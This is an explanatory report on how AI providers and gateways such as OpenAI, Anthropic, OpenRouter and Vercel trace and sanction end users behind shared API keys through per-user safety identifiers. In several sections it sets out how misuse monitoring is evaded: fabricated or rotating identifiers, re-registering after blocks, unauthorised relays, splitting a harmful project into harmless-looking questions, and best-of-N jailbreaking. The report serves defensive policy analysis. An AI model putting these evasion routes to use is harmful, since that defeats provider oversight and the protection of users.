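# Shared API keys and AI intermediaries: telling apart and acting on the users behind one credential

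## How one API key comes to carry many users

Most people who use an AI model have no dealings with the provider, the company that runs the model. They type into a tutoring app, a bank's help window or a coding tool, which sends their words to the model. Any business or service that sends other people's requests to a provider under its own credential is an intermediary, and the person or organisation whose request it passes on is an end user.

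The credential is usually an API key. An API (application programming interface) lets one program call another, and the key is a secret string that grants access to it. One key may serve a single programmer or a million people. A key that carries requests from several end users is called a pooled key. If one of those users does something harmful, the provider has to find the harm in mixed traffic and decide whom to cut off. Providers therefore ask intermediaries to attach a per-user identifier, an opaque string that marks which end user a request belongs to. But the intermediary writes that string and can omit, change or invent it. The rest of this report depends on how useful the identifier is under those conditions.

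### What reaches the provider

An API key is a bearer credential, meaning that whoever holds it can use it. The caller sends it with every request, in a labelled line called a header. OpenAI's *API Overview* tells developers to load the key on their own server and never to place it in code that runs in a browser or an app. Much of the key sharing follows from that advice, because every user's request then has to go through the developer's server, which sends it on under the developer's key.

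API keys are the lowest level of a hierarchy. The organisation is the customer that holds the contract and pays the bill, and it can divide its work into projects. The hierarchy has no level for the customer's own customers. OpenAI counts usage against the organisation and the project, and its *Admin API Keys* reference describes how an administrator can list every key with the times it was created and last used.

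A sample request in OpenAI's *Safety best practices* contains only the API key, a model name, a message, a cap on the length of the answer and a safety identifier, which is OpenAI's name for its per-user identifier field. The provider also sees the network address the connection came from and, usually, some details of the client software. Developers can add their own request number, but OpenAI asks for a new value each time, so the number helps trace a lost request but can't link two requests from the same person.

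The provider does not see who typed the message. The network address is normally that of the customer's server, and the safety identifier is the only field in the sample that refers to someone other than the customer. OpenAI recommends including this identifier but does not require it. It asks developers to hash the username or email address, which means scrambling it with a one-way function that always gives the same output for the same input. OpenAI can then recognise a returning user without learning their name.

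Anthropic is testing a more formal version called *User Profiles*, in which a platform registers each end customer, receives an ID and sends that ID with the requests it makes for them. A profile's type is "application" if the customer is an individual using a product built on the API, or "passthrough" if the customer is a company to which the platform resells access. Anthropic issues the ID, but the platform still decides whom to register and which ID to attach.

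### The kinds of intermediary

App developers are the most familiar kind of intermediary. Rogo, one of the firms quoted in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, offers AI models to financial institutions through its own product, so the bankers are Rogo's users. An agent platform is a product whose AI agents make many model calls for its users. Cognition, quoted on the same page, sells autonomous AI software engineers, and one instruction from a customer can trigger a long series of requests that no person typed.

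Gateways sell or supply access to AI models. A public gateway such as OpenRouter forwards requests to several providers for anyone who opens an account. A company gateway, run with software such as Bifrost, forwards requests for clients inside one firm. The firm keeps the provider's key in one place and gives each client a "virtual key" with its own limits.

Cloud resellers, such as Amazon Bedrock, offer models as part of a larger cloud service. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Amazon processes the data on Bedrock and keeps whatever must be retained. On Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service with an easily confused name, Anthropic handles retained data itself.

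Relays, known in China as "transfer stations", are unauthorised resellers that pool accounts and sell access through keys of their own. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans*, reported on a study of them by the security firm Team Cymru. All requests seem to come from the relay, so the provider learns neither the identity nor the location of the people behind it. The relay's operator can often tell them apart, because most of these relays run a program called sub2api or its predecessor, and the latest version includes user management and per-user billing. Willison (2026) describes two other programs popular with resellers, one-api and new-api, as legitimate products that spread requests over a pool of credentials. This adds a second difficulty, because one person's requests may arrive under several keys, each of which also carries other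 people's requests.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement both let customers use the services in products for their own users, but restrict resale. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to resell the service without its express approval. OpenAI's agreement bars them from reselling or leasing access to their accounts and from buying, selling or transferring API keys. OpenAI's later business terms also let customers build applications, according to the archive ConductAtlas.

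The terms therefore permit app developers and agent platforms, and a company gateway for staff is ordinary customer use. A cloud reseller works by agreement with the provider. Relays break the resale rule and often the regional limits. It is harder to tell from the published terms alone whether a public gateway is allowed, because that depends on approval. Anthropic's "passthrough" type does show that it allows approved resale.

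Customers who buy through a reseller don't necessarily share an API key, either. Carahsoft sells Anthropic's services to US government buyers, but under Anthropic's terms for those sales, each buyer still contracts directly with Anthropic.

Both providers hold the customer responsible for all activity under its account. Anthropic may suspend a customer when any of that customer's users breaks the rules, and it may demand information to verify the customer's identity and use. Holding the customer responsible does not identify which end user broke the rules.

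### One request on its way

A student logged in to a tutoring app asks a question about chemistry. The app's operator has her email address, her network address, everything she asked last month and perhaps her payment card. The app's server adds the same standing instructions it uses for every student and sends them with her question to OpenRouter, under the app's own OpenRouter key. OpenRouter doesn't receive her network address, because the new connection starts at the app's server. It also receives nothing from her account record unless the developer fills in OpenRouter's optional user field. In this example, the app fills that field with a hash of her account number.

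OpenRouter can now tell that this student also sent a request yesterday, though not who she is. It forwards her request under its own credential, so the provider doesn't see the app's key or address. If the provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter uses the app's identifier for her to create its own hashed identity and never passes on the raw identifier. That provider receives OpenRouter's key and address, the text and the hashed identity.

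If the string stays the same, the provider can link the student's requests, but it cannot tell whether the string stands for one student or for a classroom that shares a login. If the developer had left the field empty, all the app's requests would have reached the provider under a single account-level identity.

Much of this loss is deliberate. OpenAI does not want the email address, and OpenRouter advises developers to keep personal information out of the field. Such an identifier should let the provider recognise a person again without knowing who they are, but this works only if every party on the route handles it faithfully.

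The student's own wording does reach the provider. Chat programs also commonly resend the earlier part of a conversation with each new message, so consecutive requests overlap. A provider that distrusts the identifier can still use that text.

### Three ways an identifier fails

An identifier is withheld when the intermediary leaves it out, even without bad intent. A developer who never reads the safety guide will leave it out by default.

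A rotated identifier is one that changes while the person stays the same. OpenRouter warns developers against random strings that differ from one request to the next. Some rotation results from the provider's own rules. OpenAI accepts a session ID for visitors who have not logged in, so a visitor who starts a new session may look like a new person. OpenAI's identifiers also do not carry over between its APIs, so a developer who adds a voice feature has to pass the same value again for that feature.

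A relay could invent a thousand stable identifiers that match no real person and divide its traffic among them in whatever way looks most innocent. No one can tell from a hash alone whether it was made from an email address or a random number. Registration can make identifiers harder to fabricate if somebody checks the registrant, and Anthropic can create a link that sends an end customer of Claude Platform on AWS to a verification portal.

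Withholding is the easiest of these to spot because the field is empty. Rotation may look like many users who each appear only once. Careful fabrication looks exactly like good data, and the provider can catch it only by comparing the strings with something the intermediary does not control.

### Zero data retention

That comparison requires stored traffic, which the provider may not have. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, answers and the results of automatic classifiers. Under zero data retention, a provider does not keep the content of requests and answers after processing them. OpenAI customers need approval for this arrangement and become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies.

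Zero-data-retention agreements apply to content and have exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. It might therefore know that one key triggered a classifier forty times in a week, but if it kept none of the text, it could not later judge whether one person wrote all forty requests.

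In 2026 both companies decided that this gap had become too wide for their strongest models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks under zero retention judged each interaction on its own, while some serious risks show only across several. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero retention for everything else.

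In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Private Safety Processing runs automated checks over related interactions in storage the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. In September, Anthropic announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and sends them any flags.

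This division of labour makes sense for a bank that monitors its own employees. It works less well when the customer is an intermediary, because the intermediary then holds the evidence about end users, and the provider may need to check what the intermediary says about them. Cognition welcomed Anthropic's scheme because customer data and identities "never leave our side".

### Three tasks, and why the second matters most

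A provider dealing with a pooled key has to notice misuse, separate the users by working out which requests come from the same end user, and choose whom to act on. In that last step it chooses an enforcement unit, meaning what it will sanction: a request, a conversation, an identifier, a key, an organisation or a whole network of accounts.

Poor separation between users harms detection first. Suppose that 2,000 people share a key and send 20 requests a day each, and that one of them spends the day trying to get malware written. Those 20 requests are all of that person's traffic but only 0.05 per cent of the key's, a share that false alarms alone might produce on any large key. Dilution is the weakening of a signal when a provider averages a few abusers' requests with many harmless ones. *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in the research organisation MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, notes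 that the mixed traffic of commercial proxies can make malicious activity hard to detect.

If a provider treats a shared key as a single user, forty students who each ask one awkward question about toxins look like one person who has asked about toxins forty times. An abuser whose identifier keeps changing, however, looks like a series of new users, none of whom has done enough to cause concern.

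If a provider can't tell users apart, it can't sanction them individually either. It can refuse one request at a time, which leaves the abuser free to rephrase and try again, or it can close the key or the organisation, which causes collateral harm by cutting off people who did nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Safety checks* presents safety identifiers as a way to block individual end users rather than the entire organisation, and OpenRouter warns its customers that one end user's violation can affect a whole account if they send no identifiers. An app developer with paying users has good reason to heed that warning, but a relay that can replace a closed account from its pool has much less reason to do so.

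## OpenAI's safety identifier: blocking one user or the whole organisation

OpenAI's scheme for marking end users is the most fully documented. The company has published its identifier's purpose, the sanctions that can follow, and what may happen to customers who don't send one. The identifier replaced an older field that also affected what developers paid.

### From the "user" field to the safety identifier

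An older field, `user`, served the same purpose. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* confirms that the new field replaces it.

The `user` field also affected caching, in which the provider reuses work it has already done on the opening of a prompt and charges less for it. In the developer forum thread *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter*, OpenAI explained that it assigned requests to machines by organisation and by a hash of roughly the first 256 tokens (word fragments). The `user` value could change that assignment. A developer pointed out a drawback for apps that give every user the same long set of instructions. The discount applies only when a request reaches a machine that has already processed those instructions, and a different `user` value for each person could scatter requests across machines. An app that identified its users for safety reasons could therefore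 pay more.

OpenAI then split the field in two, with `prompt_cache_key` for caching and `safety_identifier` for tracing users. One poster in the thread was not persuaded that `safety_identifier` was worth sending, and reported hearing "zero anecdote" of a user ID ever averting a ban or exposing a bad user.

The change came around the launch of GPT-5, which OpenAI's *Changelog* dates to August 7, 2025. GPT-5 was the first model in the API that OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology and chemistry. In this area, the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous model abilities, uses "High" for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do this and applied the grade as a precaution.

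The identifier was one of the safeguards that came with the grade. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the report on the model's testing and safeguards, the company would recommend the identifier to developers whose traffic repeatedly contained requests for harmful biological information, and might revoke access for those who declined to use it. If a developer sent identifiers, OpenAI could hold back answers to a flagged end user until its monitoring system had cleared them, stop an answer partway, or reject all of that user's future requests.

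OpenAI also looked for signs that a developer was themselves trying to get around the safeguards, and could suspend that developer's access to the model or their whole account. It could also require payment or identity details before a developer could use GPT-5. These measures matter for the later history of the scheme because they don't depend on a string that the developer writes.

### The sanctions step by step

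*Safety checks* describes how OpenAI enforces its rules against individual end users and against whole organisations. These measures currently apply to risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, while cyber activity has separate rules. The text refers to GPT-5 throughout, but the code samples use the much newer GPT-6.1 Terra, so it is unclear which later models the measures cover.

The mildest sanction is delayed streaming. Normally, a model's answer appears a few words at a time as it is produced. For a user who may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can hold the answer back while it runs extra checks. Streaming begins if the answer passes; otherwise the request stops and the user sees nothing. OpenAI suggests that developers show a loading spinner during the wait.

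OpenAI blocks a safety identifier after what it calls a high-confidence policy violation, and later requests with that identifier return an error. The company says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". It asks the developer to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, because otherwise the block has little effect.

When an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue past a stated limit, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to GPT-5. Blocking individual users doesn't entirely remove this risk, since OpenAI warns that the whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations.

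OpenAI does not publish the thresholds, which could be based on the number of risky requests or on their share of all traffic. A large app would reach a count-based limit sooner than a small one whose users behave equally well, while a share-based limit could miss a few determined abusers among a lot of ordinary traffic. In the forum thread *API Policy Violation Warning*, a developer asked which measure OpenAI uses, and another participant guessed that OpenAI keeps the rules private because people who knew them could work right up to the limit.

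OpenAI orders its sanctions by how sure it has to be before applying them. The GPT-5 system card reports tests of the monitor that decides whether a biology answer gives dangerous help. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 84 per cent of the dangerous answers, but only 65 per cent of the answers it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI had tuned it to miss as little as possible and accepted more false alarms as a result. Because the examples were hard cases, these figures do not show how often the monitor errs on ordinary traffic. A monitor this accurate is good enough to justify a few seconds' delay, but an irreversible block on a person needs better evidence.

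Under these rules, OpenAI can act on a single request, an identifier or a whole organisation. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that, for its Astra models, it can also end a single conversation in which an agent may have misread its instructions. Surprisingly, neither *Safety checks* nor the cyber rules mentions blocking one API key or one project. A company that runs a tutoring app and a medical app as separate projects under one organisation could lose both because of misuse in the tutoring app.

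### The cyber rules

OpenAI states more directly what identifiers change for models with strong cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* grades GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber, released in November 2026, as Critical, a higher grade. OpenAI requires separate approval for GPT-5.6 Cyber, and customers must register the network addresses they will use before sending requests to GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI therefore already knows something about the organisation, though not who sent a given request.

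If suspicious activity in a customer's traffic passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access, and requests then return an error with the code `cyber_policy`. Suppose that a security firm has 200 analysts using the model and one of them sets off the safeguards. OpenAI may suspend all 200 if the firm sends no identifiers, or only that analyst if the firm sends a different identifier for each. OpenAI specifies that human review and warnings come before it suspends an individual user. It makes no such statement about suspending an organisation that sends no identifiers, although this affects far more people.

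A cyber suspension is easier to undo than a biology block. OpenAI refers to a seven-day period and tells customers to contact support if they need access sooner. It also acknowledges that its safeguards are still being calibrated and may sometimes flag legitimate security research. An analyst who reproduces a flaw to fix it sends much the same requests as an attacker who wants to exploit it, so a temporary suspension makes more sense.

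For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI applies the same thresholds and can also stop any single request that its classifier flags as suspicious. The error may arrive after part of the answer has already appeared. OpenAI doesn't explain this extra measure, but plausibly it acts immediately because it won't have the text later. It describes the process for these customers as otherwise largely similar, although it is hard to see how human review works without the earlier prompts.

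### A key with 10,000 users and five abusers

To compare blocking one user with blocking the whole organisation, suppose an app sends requests from 10,000 users through one key, and five of those users are trying to misuse the model.

If OpenAI blocks the organisation, all five abusers lose access, but so do the 9,995 users who did nothing wrong, or 1,999 for each abuser. The abusers can sign up with another app that uses the same model, probably within the hour. The innocent users can do that too, but they lose whatever they had stored in the first app, and the app's operator may lose the business.

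If the operator sends accurate identifiers and OpenAI blocks the right five users, nobody else is affected. OpenAI's documentation is written with this outcome in mind, but it depends on the five not regaining access.

Now suppose that blocked users can register again, that OpenAI needs three days of activity to become confident about a new identifier, and that a blocked person needs ten minutes to open a new account with a fresh email address. An abuser then has access for three days out of every three days and ten minutes, or 99.8 per cent of the time. The blocks have almost no effect, even though OpenAI makes the right decision every time.

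The result changes if blocked users cannot easily return. Suppose the operator requires a payment card and refuses cards that belonged to blocked users, and an abuser needs 30 days to obtain another. The abuser then has access for 3 days in every 33, or about 9 per cent of the time. This improvement comes entirely from the operator's registration checks, since OpenAI's monitoring is unchanged.

| Sanction | Abusers' access afterwards | Innocent users cut off |
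|---|---|---|
| Block on the organisation | None through this app | 9,995 |
| Correct per-user blocks, nobody returns | None through this app | 0 |
| Correct per-user blocks, return in 10 minutes | 99.8% of the time | 0, until OpenAI blocks the organisation |
| Correct per-user blocks, return in 30 days | 9% of the time | 0, with less risk of a later block on the organisation |

The last column is qualified because easy registration also lets blocked identifiers accumulate under the organisation. At one new identifier every three days, the five abusers use up about 600 in a year, compared with about 55 under the 30-day wait. OpenAI cannot tell that the 600 belong to five people, so the organisation appears to have 600 violators. That may well count as repeated violations, and the 9,995 innocent users may lose their access after all.

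If OpenAI wrongly blocks one innocent user in a thousand over the year, it blocks ten innocent people in the example, twice the number of real abusers. OpenAI cannot reverse those blocks, so the operator's only practical way to restore a wrongly blocked customer is to send a new identifier for that person. To OpenAI, this looks identical to a blocked abuser returning under a new identifier. An operator that corrects errors could therefore look like one that ignores blocks, unless it can explain each case to OpenAI.

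### What the intermediary stands to gain

An honest operator has good reason to send identifiers even though they are optional. Sending them takes little work, and it no longer puts the caching discount at risk, because OpenAI has separated the field from caching. Identifiers also make it much easier to find the users responsible for a problem. If each of the 10,000 users sends 20 requests a day, the app produces 1.4 million requests in the seven days that usually follow a warning. An operator who knows which five identifiers are at fault can look up five accounts instead of screening all those requests, which is possible only if it has kept the text.

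Developers cannot always screen everything in advance either. In the thread *API Policy Violation Warning*, the developer of an app with thousands of users said that checking each message with OpenAI's free moderation service, which looks for harmful content, would delay every answer by half a second to a second. Another participant noted that even customers in OpenAI's highest tier could send the service only 150,000 tokens a minute, compared with 10 million for GPT-4o. The suggested remedy was to check everything from new users and gradually check less from those with a clean record. Only the app's operator can do this fully, because only the operator knows when each person joined. OpenAI made screening easier in June 2026 by letting developers receive moderation scores with the model's answer, without making a separate call.

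However, the scheme gives operators a much clearer incentive to send identifiers than to keep abusers out. Suppose an operator's 10,000 users each pay $10 a month. Blocking the whole organisation puts $100,000 of monthly revenue at risk. Blocking five identifiers puts $50 at risk, and the operator earns that back if the five users return under new accounts. An operator who sends identifiers but checks nobody at registration therefore cuts the revenue immediately at risk by a factor of 2,000, while the misuse continues. The identifier can thus protect a careless intermediary as well as an honest one.

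OpenAI recommends that developers have users log in, suggests linking the login to an existing account such as Gmail, and notes that requiring a credit card or identity document reduces the risk further. But each of these steps also drives away some legitimate customers, so an operator who skips them may grow faster than a competitor who doesn't. If an app sends session IDs for visitors who haven't logged in, a blocked visitor can usually get a new ID by clearing the browser's cookies.

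OpenAI does more of this work when it deals with users directly. When it bans someone from its own services, it may also ban that person's other accounts, and it tries to detect and stop new ones. It can do this because it holds the person's registration details. When users share an intermediary's key, the intermediary holds those details and OpenAI has only the hash.

The threat of a block on the whole organisation is therefore the main restraint on a careless operator. OpenAI has to keep that threat credible without blocking operators who are merely unlucky, and it has not published how it distinguishes the two. If it counts blocked identifiers, an operator who reports its users accurately supplies the evidence against itself, while one who leaves the field empty reveals much less about how many people are misbehaving. The 2025 system card addressed the second case by saying that OpenAI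 could revoke access from developers who refused to provide the identifier after repeated harmful requests. *Safety checks* doesn't repeat that condition. OpenAI may still apply it, but a developer who reads only the current guide would not learn of it.

Making the field compulsory would stop developers from leaving it empty. It would not address registration, and an operator determined to avoid sanctions could fill the field with invented strings. The measures OpenAI announced alongside the identifier probably protect better against such an operator: looking for signs of circumvention and requiring the developer's own identity and payment details.

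### Warnings without a name or a request

Per-user enforcement works only if the operator learns which user to deal with, and developers have complained for years that OpenAI's warnings left this out. The complaints come from people OpenAI had sanctioned, and its evidence against them is not public, so the complaints are useful mainly as a record of what the warnings contained.

In the thread *API Policy Violation Warning*, which dates from when the `user` field was still current, one developer had received a warning that mentioned 14 days. It was unclear whether OpenAI would monitor the traffic for 14 days and then decide, or whether the developer had 14 days to fix the problem. More than a week later, the developer had made changes but had heard nothing back and did not know whether the account was still at risk. A second developer already sent user IDs and had received a warning that contained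 an ID, but that ID matched none of the app's users and wasn't in the app's format, so the developer could not tell whom to remove.

Later accounts describe similar gaps. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer was warned roughly a day after using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a tool for exporting account records. The developer appealed, and the reply identified neither the prompt nor the policy at issue. The missing detail is harder to excuse here because the developer was using their own account, with no pooled traffic, so there was no question about who the user was. OpenAI later called the feedback useful and promised to pass it on, but gave no timeline.

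An unexplained ban does more harm when many users share a key. A company wrote in *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag* that OpenAI had closed its API account and rejected its appeal without explaining what it had found. The company suspected that someone had stolen a key, but could not check without knowing which requests to look for. Another developer argued in *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information* that the model should refuse the user who makes a bad request, and objected that OpenAI cuts developers off "with no information flow, no dialog".

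OpenAI has since answered part of this criticism. On June 23, 2026 it released a Safety dashboard that shows an organisation its blocked requests in the Responses API, the company's main interface for developers, grouped by safety identifier. OpenAI also sends safety notifications through webhooks, which are automatic messages to a web address chosen by the customer. *Webhook Events*, published by OpenAI, lists one message for a warning about a safety identifier and another for its deactivation. If the customer's server doesn't respond, OpenAI retries delivery for up to 72 hours.

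The message contains only a case number and a time. The customer's software uses the number to fetch the case. According to OpenAI's *Safety* reference, the case includes an identifier for the entity concerned (presumably the safety identifier that the customer sent), the type of notice, and a reason. An operator can then suspend the right account within minutes, without waiting for someone to read an email.

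The reason field can be empty, though, and the case has no field for the request that caused the notice. OpenAI's alerts about agents that may have moved or destroyed data without permission do include the request, along with the response and the model involved. Perhaps OpenAI leaves these details out of misuse cases because an abuser could use them to find out where the limits are. An operator deciding whether a blocked customer deserves a second chance has to rely on its own logs and whatever the dashboard shows.

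These notices also help only if the organisation sends identifiers and the identifiers are genuine. An intruder with a stolen key can leave the field empty or write anything in it. An operator that keeps a list of the identifiers it has issued may still learn from a notice that an identifier is not one of its own. When the second developer reported an ID that matched none of the app's users, another participant in the thread suggested that someone else might be sending requests through the app's connection to OpenAI.

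## How OpenRouter and Vercel pass user identifiers to providers

When an app reaches a model through a gateway, the gateway receives the app's per-user identifier before the provider does. OpenRouter and Vercel both publish how they handle it. OpenRouter includes the identifier in a hash it computes, while Vercel, a web hosting company whose gateway is called AI Gateway, copies it into whichever field the provider uses. With either method, the provider can get a good identifier only if the app supplied one.

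### What a hash keeps and what it hides

A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, turns the username "alice" into 64 characters beginning 2bd806c9, and "bob" into 64 characters beginning 81b637d8. Hashing "alice" again on any computer gives the same result, so a provider that receives 2bd806c9… on Monday and on Thursday can link the two requests.

A small difference in the input produces a string with no visible connection to the first. "Alice" with a capital letter, for example, gives a string beginning 3bc51062. If an app's website stores usernames in lower case and its phone version doesn't, one customer looks like two people.

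Nobody can run the hash function backwards, but a provider with a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for matches. A single graphics card can compute billions of these hashes per second, so hashing 100 million addresses would take less than a second. An app can prevent this by mixing a secret string into each address before hashing it.

The provider can only check whether two hashed values are equal. This doesn't establish how many people are behind them, because a classroom that shares one login has one hash, and one person with three email addresses can have three.

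### OpenRouter's hashed identity

In the tutoring-app example, OpenRouter turned the developer's `user` value into a hashed identity, or used one identity for the whole account if the field was empty. It probably combines the developer's value with something that identifies the account. Otherwise two unrelated apps that both have a "user_12345" would send the same identity, and blocking one person would also block the other. In its guide, OpenRouter does not name the hash function, list the other inputs, mention a secret or state whether every provider gets the same hashed identity for the same person. It also doesn't list the providers that require one, so a developer cannot tell from the guide whether a particular request carries an identity.

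OpenRouter began describing this scheme only recently. In June 2026, its *User Tracking* still presented the field as a way for developers to track their own users and improve their reports. It suggested an email hash as one possible value, but did not mention that OpenRouter would also hash whatever the developer sent or that a provider might block someone because of it. A developer who filled the field with session labels for a usage chart then may not realise that the same labels can now determine whom a provider blocks.

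OpenRouter also accepts a `safety_identifier` field in its Responses API. This field sets the identity sent to the provider but does not count towards the developer's per-user records. A developer who uses both fields must keep them consistent, or a provider's complaint about one person will be hard to match to the usage reports.

Organisations can also register their end users with OpenRouter. Registration does not create a login or credential. The registered value must exactly match the one on each request, including capitalisation. Deactivating a registered user changes only the record and does not block that user's requests, so an operator has to take a separate step to stop an abuser's traffic.

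### Vercel's field mapping

Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a single setting, `safetyIdentifier`, that the gateway translates for each provider. The gateway passes the value as `safety_identifier` to OpenAI's models and to models that Meta serves, and as `metadata.user_id` to Anthropic's models. Vercel tells developers to send a random ID or a hash and to leave out personal information, but it doesn't describe any hashing of its own. If a developer sends an email address anyway, the provider will apparently receive it.

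Gateways often retry a failed request with a different model or provider, which is called a fallback. Vercel keeps the user identifier during a fallback, so if OpenAI's service is down and Anthropic answers instead, Anthropic receives the same identifier. Each company still has only the requests it served, so neither has the full history of a user whose requests alternate between them.

A developer can set an identifier in several places, so Vercel ranks them. A value set specifically for OpenAI or Anthropic comes first, followed by the gateway's general setting, the `safety_identifier` field of a chat request, and finally the old `user` field. If a developer sets a hash of the account number for OpenAI and a session ID as the general value, OpenAI will receive a stable identifier. If the request falls back to Anthropic, Anthropic will receive the session ID, which changes with each visit.

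Vercel limits the user identifier to 64 characters, the length of a SHA-256 hash in hexadecimal, and in chat requests it cuts off anything longer. Adding "user_" in front of a hash therefore removes the hash's last five characters, which is harmless because the rest is still unique in practice. But an app that puts a 64-character company label in front of a short user number would give all its users the same identifier, because the number would be cut off.

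For embedding requests, which convert text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, Vercel passes on only the `user` field, and only to OpenAI.

Vercel warns that without user identifiers, a provider may act against all of a team's traffic, but it doesn't explain how the provider would distinguish that team from Vercel's other customers. If the team supplies its own provider key, the provider can identify the team by that key. For traffic under Vercel's key, Vercel's page doesn't mention anything like OpenRouter's account-level identity.

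### Three users of one app

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe send a total of six requests through the same app, which uses OpenRouter to reach a provider that requires a user identity. The table shows the identity the provider receives with each request. The values are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Request | Stable identifiers | No identifiers | New random value each time |
|---|---|---|---|
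| 1, from Ana | 7c1e | a400 | 19f3 |
| 2, from Ben | e05b | a400 | 8d2a |
| 3, from Ana | 7c1e | a400 | c671 |
| 4, from Chloe | 3fa9 | a400 | 04be |
| 5, from Ben | e05b | a400 | f52d |
| 6, from Ana | 7c1e | a400 | 6b90 |
| Users the provider counts | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Suppose Ana splits a harmful project into three innocent-looking questions. With stable identifiers, the provider can review requests 1, 3 and 6 together and block 7c1e. Without them, Ana's questions are mixed with Ben's and Chloe's, and blocking a400 cuts off all three people.

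Random values are worse than none here. Blocking 6b90 has no effect because that value never appears again. The provider receives OpenRouter's key with every request, and only a400 marked these six as coming from one OpenRouter account. If the random values replace a400 and OpenRouter sends no separate marker for the account (its guide mentions none), the provider also can't tell the six requests apart from the rest of OpenRouter's traffic.

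### What Anthropic does with the identifier

Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference for its main API, describes `metadata.user_id` as an external identifier for the user associated with a request. The field is optional, and its value should be opaque and at most 512 characters long. Anthropic may use it "to help detect abuse". OpenAI publishes escalating sanctions for its own field, but in this reference Anthropic doesn't promise to block only the person behind an identifier or mention any penalty for leaving the field empty.

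Anthropic's newer User Profiles can include much more information. The example in *Create User Profile* has fields for the user's country, hashes of their email address and name, the date they joined the platform, and the platform's own reference for them. The joining date would help to identify an existing user who looks new because their `user_id` has changed, provided that the platform reports the date truthfully. Anthropic's *List User Profiles* warns that these details are "not verified by Anthropic". The older version of the reference field did not have to be unique, so two profiles could have the same reference.

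Two other parts of a profile involve someone besides the platform. A profile can hold trust grants, which Anthropic approves or refuses, and the example shows an active one for cyber work. A platform can also ask Anthropic to bill the customer behind a profile directly, but Anthropic rejects the request unless that customer has linked its own Anthropic organisation to the profile and allowed the platform to bill it. A platform would find it much harder to invent an organisation with a billing account that agrees to pay than to invent an email hash. Direct billing is optional, however, and suits companies better than students.

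### Azure, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud

Cloud platforms add a complication, because the company that built the model may not be the one that runs it or watches for abuse.

Microsoft's Azure has had a `user` field for OpenAI models for years. In *How does the "user" parameter work in Azure OpenAI Service*, an answer on Microsoft's help forum, dupammi (2024) described the field as a unique identifier that helps the service detect abuse. That same month, Qiyang (2024) announced a monitoring feature that would show Azure's customers which of their end users might be abusive.

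Microsoft has since added a more detailed set of optional fields called `UserSecurityContext`. Customers can use them to send an end user's ID, the user's IP address and the app's name, which gives Microsoft some of the information it normally loses when requests pass through the app's server. Microsoft's login system assigns the ID when it authenticates the user, so an honest customer doesn't make up its own. These details go into security alerts for the customer's staff, who can then block the user. Microsoft doesn't describe using them to decide its own sanctions. If a developer misspells a field's name, the request still succeeds, so an app could run for months before the developer notices that the data is missing.

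The closest equivalent on Amazon Bedrock, described in AWS's *Per-request metadata tagging*, is a set of up to 16 labels that customers can attach to a request, one of which can name a user. AWS writes the labels to the customer's own logs only if the customer has turned logging on. AWS doesn't enforce the use of labels. The page advises against including personal information in them, although its sample code contains an email address.

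AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* mentions no end-user identifier. If AWS suspects a violation, it emails the address on the customer's account and may suspend the customer's access. AWS does not share retained prompts and answers with the companies that made the models.

Vercel sends `metadata.user_id` with requests to Anthropic's models on Bedrock, but neither Vercel, Anthropic nor AWS states whether anyone reads the field there. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that one Bedrock endpoint takes requests in the same format as Anthropic's own API, but Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that AWS operates the system that answers them. A developer could therefore send carefully chosen identifiers through Vercel to Bedrock and get no protection from them. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the models and processes the requests itself, so it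 can read the field.

Google also directs enforcement at the customer on its platform, formerly Vertex AI. It may contact a customer about flagged prompts and suspend that customer for severe or repeated abuse. It mentions no field for identifying the customer's own users. For Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, customers must allow Google to share prompts and responses with Anthropic, but Google does not specify whether it includes an identifier with them.

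For one restricted Gemini model, Google creates "anonymized shingles" from the logs and analyses patterns of use. Shingles are usually short overlapping runs of words, used to find near-copies of a text without comparing whole documents. If Google uses the term this way, it could detect the same prompt sent under different identifiers, because it would be comparing what the user wrote rather than the identifier the customer chose.

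### Two gateways and longer chains

Suppose Ana uses one app that goes through OpenRouter and another that goes through Vercel, and both apps hash her email address in the same way. Vercel passes the hash on unchanged, while OpenRouter uses it to compute a different hash. If both requests reach the same provider, the provider receives two unrelated strings and counts Ana as two people. If she sends thirty suspicious requests in a week, split evenly between the apps, the provider sees fifteen from each apparent user, which may be too few to attract attention.

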